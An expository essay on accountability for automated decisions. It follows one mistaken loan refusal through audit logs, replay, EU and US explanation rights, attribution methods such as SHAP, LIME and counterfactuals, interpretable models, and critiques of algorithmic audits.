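A chain cannot reveal an event that was never recorded in it. If an officer refuses a sixth applicant by telephone and logs nothing, the five existing entries still pass every check. An entry that was false when it was written also gets a valid fingerprint. To find missing entries, the auditor has to compare the log with an independent count, such as the number of applications received or refusal letters posted.

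### Replaying a decision

As Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, an audit trail shows the order of events but does not prove that one caused another. The log entry shows that the system received the late payment as an input and returned a refusal. The investigator has to run the decision again without the late payment to find out whether it changed the outcome.

The investigator should first rerun the model on the unchanged file. If it returns the original score of 0.25, the replay is faithful, and a score of 0.55 after removing the late payment shows how much the payment affected the result. If the unchanged file returns 0.31, something else about the system is different, and the investigator cannot tell how much of any later change is due to removing the payment.

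A faithful replay needs the same trained model, threshold and surrounding software, including any rules for filling in missing values. Keeping the training data and code is a poor substitute for keeping the model itself, because with some methods even the order in which the training data arrives changes the resulting model (Hauer, Krafft and Zweig, 2023, *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability*). The replay also needs the inputs as they were when the decision was made. If the supplier has since corrected its match and the investigator fetches the data again, the model will return 0.55 and the replay will not show the original error.

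Language models make all this harder. If the lender had used one to read the application and recommend a decision, Ojewale and colleagues would have the lender log the model version, the instructions, the settings that control how varied its answers are, any documents or tools it could consult, and any safety filters. Even with all of these recorded, the model may give a different answer the second time, because it usually builds its text by choosing each fragment at random from a weighted list. The lender can remove most of this variation by setting the model to always choose the most likely fragment, but when two fragments are almost equally likely, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ too. If the lender uses the model through another company's service, that company may have altered or withdrawn the version.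 Any web page the model consulted may also have changed.

The investigator can still run the application through the model many times. If the model recommends refusal in 90 of 100 runs with the late payment and in 10 of 100 without it, the payment clearly affects the recommendation. But these runs show only how the model tends to behave. The investigator needs the output saved in the log to know what the model produced on 14 May.

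### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this record-keeping compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says these include credit scoring systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

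Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a face in a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not expressly require a lender to log the source of a late payment or the officer who checked it, although the biometric rules require something close to both. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and versions are not enough for compliance when people and AI work together, because many serious failures arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Cobbe and colleagues hold a similar view.

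Article 19, reproduced by the law firm activemind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same rule for deployers. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Six months is short for some disputes. An applicant who saves for a year before questioning the refusal could find that the lender has lawfully deleted the evidence, unless the system's purpose or another law calls for a longer period.

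None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the group of uses that includes credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender that introduces its model before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid the logging rules for years.

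### Privacy, surveillance and cost

A log of decisions about people creates a risk for them. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a leak could expose vulnerable people, and that police or surveillance programmes may take an interest in the records. To limit the risk, they propose recording only what is relevant and proportionate, encrypting it, restricting access and logging every access. Ojewale and colleagues add that organisations should prefer recording facts about an exchange, such as its time and length, to recording its text. Their library stores fingerprints of requests and answers, so it can confirm that a copy is genuine without holding the text.

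However, nobody can replay a decision from a fingerprint. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the trail could point to fuller logs under stricter control, which would keep replay possible but leave the sensitive text stored somewhere. Fingerprints of short facts also protect very little. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer can try them all almost instantly. In the loan case, though, privacy and traceability hardly conflict, because the lender can log the identifier P-7731 and leave the other person's details with the supplier.

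Staff also have reason to worry. The entry for the refusal shows that Officer 16 took 20 seconds and opened no source records. An auditor needs to know this because it suggests that the human check was a formality. But a manager could use the same timings to punish slow officers, which would make the checks worse. Ojewale and colleagues answer that logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers, and that access must be legitimate, proportionate and open to audit. This is more a principle than a safeguard, since the employer usually controls access. A stronger rule would let investigators see individual timings only when examining a particular complaint. Article 26 will require employers to inform workers before subjecting them to a high-risk system, but this may not cover an officer who only uses one to assess other people.

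The remaining objection is cost. Hauer and colleagues argue that regulators should weigh the expense of each transparency measure against what it reveals, and they sort the measures into low and high cost to help. Ojewale and colleagues expect little extra work for developers, because their library attaches to existing tools with little new code. But that doesn't account for the cost of storing and reading the records, and they acknowledge that a busy system can generate millions of them.

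Storage would cost the lender little. At 2 kilobytes an entry, 10,000 decisions a year would take up 20 megabytes, less than a short video. Reading every entry, at 15 minutes each, would take 2,500 hours, more than one person works in a year, so the lender would have to sample the entries or search them by computer. A search for refusals based on a late payment matched by name alone would take seconds, but only if the lender had logged how the supplier made each match.

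## The case for explaining each decision to the person affected

Nobody at the lender knows that the applicant never missed the payment, so nobody there has a reason to look up record P-7731. The applicant knows, but received only a standard letter. Those who want organisations to explain every decision argue that the person affected, like this applicant, often knows a fact that the system lacks but cannot offer it without learning the grounds for the decision.

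### What people can do with reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* starts from people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People want to influence the rules they live under, hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness, and plan their lives so that they can meet the rules. Planning depends on accountability, because saving for years towards a loan makes little sense if a clerical error can get the application rejected and nobody will correct the mistake.

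Vredenburgh argues that this interest justifies a right to explanation only if it matters a great deal to many people, something threatens it, and explanations protect it better than the alternatives without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably reject. The right applies only to institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, which can include a lender where people need credit for ordinary plans such as buying a home.

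One objection is that people need only evidence of a wrong, which is easier to provide than an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. Each application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and the friend's tip was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint, though the family never received an explanation.

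But most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and Vredenburgh doubts they would have known what to do with the tip. A person who learns that a credit score cost them a job may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor sign. To object, they need to know why the employer uses the score.

Vredenburgh therefore asks for two kinds of explanation. People need to know the rule and the reasons for thinking it appropriate so that they can dispute a decision, and they need to know what generally leads to the result they want so that they can do better next time. Neither explanation requires a full account of the computation. For example, an Australian algorithm for detecting welfare debts assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to seasonal workers who had earned little or nothing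 in the weeks when they claimed benefits. People could criticise that assumption once they knew the general method.

The loan applicant needed to know more than the general rule that late payments lower the estimate. That rule is true and reasonable, so the applicant would have had no reason to object without learning that the lender had a late payment on file.

It is harder to settle whether organisations can afford to give useful explanations. A detailed explanation may be too complicated for most people to use, a simple one may omit what matters, and tailoring one to each person could overburden the organisation. Vredenburgh proposes explaining the rules at a high level and providing free experts to help people apply them. As evidence that organisations can afford this, the paper cites British guidance that employers should set clear rules of conduct and record their reasons for disciplinary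 action. This precedent fits a manager with a few cases a year better than a lender with 10,000 applications, though software can produce a basic explanation very cheaply.

Some philosophers reject the right to an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes critics who think the right demands more transparency of algorithms than anyone expects of service companies, public policy or even science. Others doubt that laypeople have the statistical and specialist knowledge to use an explanation. One suggested alternative is for independent institutions to establish that a model is safe, much as they do for medicines. Huang and Grote reply that such proposals give the affected person no role.

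In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) think explanations are necessary but expect less of them. They distinguish two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable when its rules are too complex for anyone to follow, even with full access to them. It is nonintuitive when people can follow a rule but cannot see why it should hold. Suppose the lender's model gave lower estimates to people who apply after midnight. The lender could state this rule in one sentence of a letter, but the applicant still could not judge whether it was reasonable.

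According to Selbst and Barocas, people usually rely on intuition to judge a decision once it has been explained. This works for obviously good or bad rules, but organisations value machine learning largely because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed. To judge those patterns, a reviewer has to know how the lender developed the model and what alternatives it considered, so records are still needed. They argue that American credit law and European data protection law deal almost entirely with inscrutability, the difficulty of understanding how a model reaches its decisions.

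### Rights to an explanation in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if the law authorises them. In the first two cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. But State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, point out that an express right to an explanation appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the regulation's introductory text and is not binding by itself.

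Article 15 is binding, and it entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about what this meant and who had to provide the information. The Court of Justice of the European Union has partly answered both questions.

The first case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a bank turned down a woman's loan application, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method, withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would owe no explanation and the lender would be unable to give one.

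*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that saying how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the credit agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or authority, which weighs the competing interests.

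The loan applicant might first have to argue that Officer 16's confirmation does not count as a human decision, because Article 22 does not apply if it does. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority to change the result, which a lender would struggle to show for a 20-second check. The applicant can avoid this argument by using another part of Article 15, which entitles people to a copy of their data and any available information about its source, whether or not a machine made the decision. Article 16 then gives them a right to have inaccurate data corrected. In a case of mistaken identity, these rights may be more useful than an account of the model's logic, if the applicant thinks to use them.

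Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human has the final say. Someone significantly and adversely affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. A person refused a loan probably cannot use it before 2 December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk systems begin to apply to credit scoring. The exact start date is debatable because Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules.

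Borrowers have had a more specific right since 20 November 2026, when the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's ability to repay, the consumer can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, and can ask a person to review the decision. A lender that refuses credit because of a database search must also tell the consumer the result, the database it consulted and the categories of data it used. These details would lead the loan applicant almost directly to the error. However, the directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above 100,000 euros, and consumers rely on national laws to put it into effect.

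### American notices and Colorado's new law

American lenders have had to give reasons for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to request them. It cannot simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders normally give no more than four reasons. One reason on the regulation's sample form is "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", and an applicant who had always paid on time would know at once that it was wrong.

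Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a report from a consumer reporting agency must also name the agency in its notice and tell the applicant how to get a free copy of the report and dispute its contents. American law therefore gives the loan applicant a fairly complete way to trace the refusal to the stranger's record. But these notices cover credit and decisions that rely on consumer reports, so a job applicant screened out by an employer's own software may hear nothing.

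Colorado is about to extend the idea to other fields, including housing, education, insurance and employment. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), the governor signed the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act on 14 May 2026. It replaces a broader AI law from 2024 that never took effect. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new act drops the earlier law's mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, and focuses on disclosure after adverse outcomes. In effect, Colorado now aims to help people discover wrongs after they happen rather than prevent them before a system is used.

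The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 11 August the Colorado Department of Law published draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which it revised on 6 October. The August draft gave deployers 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the system's role and the principal reasons. If a reason was an inference or a score, the deployer had to say so and identify the data behind it. A deployer that could not explain how its system had influenced the decision would be breaking the law.

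The August draft also required the deployer to name, on request, every source of the data, including the original source of any data that it bought through an intermediary. People could correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as this was commercially reasonable. A lender that already sent a federal notice did not need to send a second set of reasons, but it had to add the information about sources and rights.

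The August draft accepted "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough reasons. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of a comment on the October draft, Kerry Thornhill argues that naming a category of data tells people too little. A job applicant who hears that an employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to check, but one who hears that the record shows four months of relevant experience, and that the employer requires twelve, can question the record or how the employer applied the requirement. Similarly, "payment history" might puzzle the loan applicant, while the date of the late payment and the name of the creditor would expose the mix-up.

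Business groups want the rules to require less and take effect later. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions go beyond the act or are unworkable, and that the state has published no quantitative estimate of their cost. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups asked for stronger rules. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's act, though the two differ greatly in which systems they cover.

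### Shapley values

These laws require reasons but do not specify how to extract them from a model. One common approach is to use a feature attribution, an explanation that assigns each input a share of the model's output. The best-known way to calculate the shares comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 asked how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. State and colleagues describe SHAP, a method published by Lundberg and Lee in 2017 that treats a model's inputs as the team and its output as the winnings.

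Suppose the lender's model uses only two inputs, income and the late payment. Its average output for all applicants is 0.60. The average is 0.50 when only the refused applicant's income is known, 0.45 when only the late payment is known, and 0.25 when both are known. The question is how to divide the drop of 0.35, from 0.60 to 0.25, between the two inputs.

The effect of each input depends on which one becomes known first, so the method tries both orders and takes the average.

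| Order | Effect of income | Effect of late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25 |
| Late payment first | 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20 | 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.15 | −0.20 |

The shares add up to −0.35, exactly the gap between this applicant and the average. A lender could rank the negative shares and list the largest first in its letter, so the applicant would read that the late payment was the main reason.

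With more inputs, the calculation is the same but longer. Write v(S) for the average output when the inputs in the set S are known, and n for the number of inputs. The share of input i is:

share of i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change when input i becomes known after those in S. For two inputs, each fraction is one half. For 20 inputs there are over a million sets, so most software estimates the shares from a sample or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

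The late payment's Shapley value of −0.20 does not predict what would happen if the late payment were removed from the applicant's record. The model would then return 0.55, but an applicant who added 0.20 back to the estimate would get 0.45 and wrongly conclude that the lender would have refused anyway. The two figures differ because the Shapley calculation treats the late payment as unknown, not absent. To work out v for income alone, the software keeps the applicant's income and fills in the late payment from other applicants' files. If one applicant in six has a late payment, the result is 5/6 × 0.55 + 1/6 × 0.25 = 0.50. The calculation compares the applicant's record with this mixture and then averages over the two orders, so the Shapley values divide up the difference between this applicant's estimate and the average estimate.

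The lender also has to choose how to fill in the unknown inputs. Suppose the model receives applicants' postcodes but gives them no weight, and people in some postcodes earn more than others. If the software draws the missing incomes from all applicants, the postcode's share is zero. If it draws them only from people with the same postcode, knowing the postcode changes the average output, so the postcode gets a share even though the model gives it no weight. Each method has a legitimate use, but a letter that lists postcode as a reason would mislead someone who wants to know what the model used.

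State and colleagues showed SHAP and other explanations of a credit decision to legal experts who work on AI. They collected nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. Nine people are too few to measure how common this difficulty is, but they had far more relevant training than most loan applicants.

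### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", replaces a complicated model with a simple one that is accurate only near a single case. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in 2016. For the loan, it would work as follows:

1. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the application, with different incomes, debts and payment records.
2. It runs each copy through the lender's model and collects the estimates.
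3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the real application.
4. It fits a simple formula to the weighted results and reports how much each input matters in that formula.

Suppose the applicant earns 30,000 dollars a year and the software arrives at this formula:

estimate = 0.25 + 0.011 for each extra 1,000 dollars of income + 0.30 if there is no late payment

The applicant can read this without knowing anything about the model. The formula gives the late payment a weight of 0.30, while the payment's Shapley value was −0.20. Both figures are correct, because LIME estimates the effect of changing this application, while Shapley values divide the prediction's difference from the average among the inputs.

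The formula becomes less reliable farther from the application. For an income of 48,000 dollars, it predicts about 0.45, which would mean a refusal. If the model's estimate rises faster as income grows, the model might return 0.50 and approve the loan. The lender also has to decide how close a copy must be to the application to count, and this choice can change the formula. Because the software creates the copies at random, even two runs with the same settings may produce different formulas unless it uses enough copies.

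### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. Sandra Wachter and two colleagues proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain decisions without examining the model's internal workings, and Huang and Grote call it the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand and respond to decisions about them. It takes little computation, works with any model, and relies on a kind of reasoning that children develop between the ages of about five and twelve.

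The software looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. If x is the real application, x′ an altered one and f the lender's model, the task is:

find the x′ that minimises distance(x, x′), provided that f(x′) ≥ 0.50

The difficulty is to define distance, since there is no natural way to compare 1,000 dollars of income with one late payment. A common solution divides each change by how much that input typically varies between applicants. Suppose the applicant has debts of 12,000 dollars, incomes typically vary by 12,000 dollars and debts by 5,000, and the lender decides to count the removal of a late payment as 1. The search could then find four ways to get the loan:

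| Change to the application | Model's estimate | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| No late payment | 0.55 | 1 |
| Income of 48,000 dollars instead of 30,000 | 0.50 | 18/12 = 1.5 |
| Income of 39,000 dollars and debts of 7,000 | 0.50 | 9/12 + 5/5 = 1.75 |
| Debts of 2,000 dollars instead of 12,000 | 0.50 | 10/5 = 2 |

All four statements are true, and the letter gives the first only because of the scale. If the lender counted a late payment as 2, the letter would tell the applicant that an income of 48,000 dollars would have been enough. Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. They warn that a decision-maker could choose whichever true explanation suits its interests.

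The best counterfactual depends on what the applicant wants to do. For recourse, it should involve something the person can change, so designers often exclude fixed characteristics such as age. A designer might also exclude past payments, since nobody can undo them, but that would remove the only row of the table that could alert the applicant to the error. Huang and Grote make a similar point about discrimination, where a person who suspects it needs to know whether a different race or sex would have changed the result, but designers looking for practical advice leave those traits out. They conclude that a single counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both recourse and contestation.

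Even as practical advice, counterfactuals are incomplete. They describe a different application without saying how the applicant could achieve it, and they usually change one input while holding the others fixed, although in practice inputs affect one another. An applicant who takes a second job to raise their income may also pay off debts faster, and could then qualify sooner than the second row suggests. One who borrows to pay for training may at first be further from qualifying. Some researchers therefore want the software to search for the easiest way to qualify, using a model of how one change leads to others.

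The lender could send several counterfactuals, but the list soon becomes long. A model might reject a candidate it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of the candidate's own race. Ruling out such cases requires testing every combination of trait changes. Three yes-or-no traits give seven combinations, and ten give 1,023.

Huang and Grote would instead let people put their own questions to the model. A loan applicant could ask what the estimate would be with a higher income, less debt or a clean payment record, rather than rely on scenarios the lender chooses. The number of questions would need a limit, because someone who asks enough could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Since people may not know which questions to ask, Huang and Grote also want case workers to help them, which makes this much more expensive than an automated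 letter. It is unclear whether any of these explanations reliably reveals errors, and Huang and Grote are pessimistic about counterfactuals used alone.

### Models that people can read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read instead of explaining black box models. The lender could, for example, give one point for each 1,000 dollars of income, subtract two for each 1,000 dollars of debt, subtract 20 for a late payment, and approve anyone who scores zero or more. The applicant would score 30 − 24 − 20 = −14 and could see that without the late payment the score would be 6, enough for approval.

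Rudin first argues that a simplified explanation of a complex model must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, the organisation could use the explanation and discard the model. At a lender with 10,000 applications a year, an explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time would misstate the decision for 1,000 people.

The second is that complexity often adds little accuracy. For data made up of meaningful items, such as incomes and payment records, Rudin finds that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones once researchers have prepared the data carefully. In Rudin's example, a short list of rules using only age, sex and number of past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as the commercial score that ProPublica had analysed. Rudin also expects simple models to exist for many other problems, because when many models fit the data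 about equally well, some are likely to be simple.

A third argument, which applies directly to the loan, is that an explanation can help the person concerned find errors in the data. The commercial score could draw on more than 130 items of information. If the people entering them get one item in a hundred wrong, about 73 per cent of files with 130 items will contain at least one error. The person can check three items far more easily than 130.

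One reply is that readable models are sometimes less accurate. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, share Rudin's low opinion of explanations added afterwards, which they call "fool's gold", and favour readable models where these are appropriate. But they accept that this may mean choosing a less accurate model, in medicine and elsewhere, and they want policymakers to acknowledge that trade-off openly. Simple models are also hard to build for photographs, speech and free text, where a single pixel or word means little without the rest.

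Vredenburgh defends using a complex model to make decisions and simpler rules to explain them, a practice Rudin opposes. It keeps the benefits of the complex model, and the rules can be useful even if they are only approximately true. This defence is reasonable when people want general guidance for the future, but it is less convincing when someone disputes a particular refusal, because the rules may give a different result from the model in that person's case.

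Reading a model also does not settle whether its rules are acceptable. Anyone who reads Rudin's rearrest rules can see that they treat young men as more dangerous because of their age and sex. Selbst and Barocas would say that the rules are not inscrutable but still need a justification from outside the model.

The lender could compare a readable model with the complex one by testing both on past loans at the same level of risk. If both approve nearly the same number of people who went on to repay, the lender has little reason to keep the complex one. If the readable model would turn away another 300 good borrowers a year, the lender has to weigh those refusals against everyone's ability to check the reasons for their decisions. Past loans give only a partial answer, because the lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

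## The case against relying on audits

Comparing two models may show a lender which one makes fewer mistakes, but not whether anyone should use a model for a given purpose. Suppose the lender built a model to find people who would borrow at very high interest and never clear the debt, because those customers bring in the most money. Even if the model were equally accurate for every group, and the lender logged each decision and explained it truthfully to the borrower, the borrowers would still end up in permanent debt.

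In 2023 the AI Now Institute argued that policymakers were giving audits too much attention. It accepted that more openness about AI systems is valuable, but asked what governments lose when they centre their policy on audits.

### When the purpose is the problem

An auditor compares a system with a standard, which usually describes how well the system should do its task. If the task itself is objectionable, passing the audit can make the task look respectable. The AI Now Institute quotes critics Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who fear that work on algorithmic fairness stops people from asking a more basic question: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?"

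Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, apply this objection to hiring software. They imagine an employer that uses three tools in a row. One invites people to apply, another ranks their CVs, and the last analyses video interviews for signs of trustworthiness. An auditor could remove a bias against women from the CV ranking, but this would not help women who never received an invitation. The video tool has a deeper fault, because its makers have no sound evidence that a face reveals whether someone is trustworthy. Equalising its scores for men and women would not make it valid. Even an employer that rejected half its applicants by tossing a coin would have an impact ratio close to 1.

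Sloane and colleagues respond by widening the audit to record what the tool assumes about people and where those assumptions came from. The auditor can then test them. For example, software that scores personality assumes that personality is stable, so it fails by its maker's own theory if the same person gets a very different score after saving a CV in another file format.

This exposes tools that cannot do what their sellers promise, but the model that finds profitable debtors works well. An auditor's judgment of it depends on whose interests the auditor considers. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, writes in mathbabe's *black box auditing is fine* (2024) that an audit should establish whether any group of stakeholders is being treated badly. An auditor who counted the borrowers as stakeholders would find the harm even if the model was accurate. Someone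 with political or legal authority would still have to decide whether to allow it.

### Vague standards

The AI Now Institute complains that auditors and companies have not settled which harms count. Its main example is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to undergo annual independent audits of how they deal with "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights. The term is so broad that an ambitious auditor could examine almost anything, but a company or a cautious auditor could also choose the harms that threaten the business least. O'Neil has said she would never take on an audit of Facebook, because its harms are too scattered for any template to cover.

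The detailed rules give the companies even more latitude. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, point out that the platform proposes the initial benchmarks for its own audit. An auditor with reservations about those benchmarks can still give a verdict of "positive with comments". Auditors can also omit part of the audit if they explain why it was impossible. Terzis and colleagues expect them to use this exemption for questions about society, which are the hardest to measure and may matter most.

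*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors followed the approach used in financial auditing, checking that a company has written controls and that these work on the day of the check. This approach suits financial records better than a recommendation system that responds to its users. The paper cites earlier research on TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok told these accounts "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for showing them 34 per cent of their videos. An auditor who checked only that users received an explanation would have passed TikTok.

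Solarova and colleagues conclude that auditors should test platforms more thoroughly, by running simulated accounts and recording what they receive. The AI Now Institute prefers inspections in which a regulator investigates a possible breach of a clear rule, as Australia's competition regulator did with the ranking algorithm of the travel site Trivago. Such an inspection is still an audit in the broad sense, so the two sides mainly disagree about who should examine systems and against what standard.

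### How a weak audit protects a company

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) lists what a weak audit leaves unclear: who conducted it, what they examined, why, and by what method and standard. The lender could hire a firm to review its "responsible lending", show it the model but not the name matching, and never define what result would count as a failure. It could then advertise an independent audit and cite the certificate against an applicant who complained of mistaken identity.

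Google's privacy record shows how misleading a favorable audit can be. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment, which measures the company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, but during the same period it lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

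Even independent and critical auditors may achieve little if nobody has to act on their findings. In 2020, the civil rights audit that Facebook had commissioned was scathing about the company, but Facebook promised to adopt more of the proposals, not all of them.

A weak audit can also influence a court. Jin and colleagues found that the American standard for DNA software requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they can do with little or no testing. In one federal case, the court found that the software complied with the relevant standards and counted this in favour of admitting its results. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, an ICLR blog post, describes a similar effect outside court, where regulators who see a finished audit may decide that they need not investigate. Sloane and colleagues feared that New York City's audit law, then a bill, could become a "bureaucratic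 shield" for unscrupulous companies.

Auditors can reply that this is an argument for better audits, and the German Marshall Fund agrees. It cites the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checked nine government algorithms against a published framework and failed six. It also points out that financial auditing began just as loosely. Auditors in mid-nineteenth-century England had no uniform standards or required qualifications. American public companies did not have to publish audited accounts until after the crash of 1929, and Congress tightened oversight of auditors after the Enron scandal in the early 2000s. Investors can now sue auditors who miss false statements.

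That history gives some grounds for hope, but the improvement took more than a century and followed repeated disasters. Companies may also treat a clear standard as the most they need to do. A lender that must keep its impact ratio above 0.8, for example, has little reason to aim for 0.95.

### Who does the work and who gains

The AI Now Institute also objects that audits leave much of the work of finding harm to researchers and affected communities, who have the least money for it. Inviting communities to take part in audits can add to their work. Microsoft, Google, IBM and Amazon have promoted their own auditing tools. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, who objected to Colorado's draft rules this year, told Congress in 2022 that prescriptive regulation was premature and that the Chamber supported voluntary frameworks. The institute concludes that large companies accept procedural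 duties because they can absorb the cost. Small companies may find this harder. A $100,000 audit would take 10 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $1 million, but only 0.001 per cent at one that earns $10 billion.

Lawmakers can put more of the work on companies. A 2021 bill in Washington, D.C., proposed to prohibit discriminatory algorithmic decisions and to make businesses audit themselves every year, keep records for five years and report to the attorney general. Because companies would conduct the audits as well as pay for them, the attorney general would need staff who could spot a poor one. Lawsuits also leave a burden on injured people, few of whom have a lawyer in the family, as Kyle Behm did.

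The AI Now Institute's most serious objection is that audits displace stronger reforms. Auditors can point to cases where audits helped bring about such reforms. *Outsider Oversight* credits outside investigations with voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits and the withdrawal or redesign of algorithms. The institute also calls independent audits such as Gender Shades pivotal in galvanising campaigns. But outsiders conducted those audits, and the institute mainly criticises audit procedures that companies run or laws prescribe. Neither side has shown whether legislatures that passed audit laws would otherwise have passed anything stronger.

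### Harm that appears in no decision

An audit of decisions can also miss people who were never the subject of one. Suppose a welfare office uses software to detect fraud. In one district, false alarms lead to frightening investigations, and neighbours stop claiming benefits they are owed.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible families | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Families that apply | 900 | 600 |
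| Families approved | 810 | 540 |
| Share of applicants approved | 90% | 90% |
| Share of eligible families approved | 81% | 54% |

The impact ratio is 1 because the office approves the same share of applicants in both districts. The log has no entries for families who never applied, and the office has no decision to explain to them. The harm appears only in the last row, where District B's rate is two-thirds of District A's.

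Surveillance can also do harm that an audit misses. If the police put 40 face-recognition cameras in one neighbourhood and two in another, people in the first might stop attending political meetings or a mosque, even if every match is correct and every arrest lawful. An auditor measuring false matches would find nothing wrong. If the residents had chosen the standard, they might have asked the auditor to check whether they could go to a meeting without the police knowing.

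Other harms are spread across several organisations. *Data Patching* (2026) observes that the conditions for an audit are easier to meet when the audit covers a single bounded system. If ten lenders bought the same wrongly matched payment record, each lender's auditor would find at most one bad refusal, while the applicant could not borrow from any of them.

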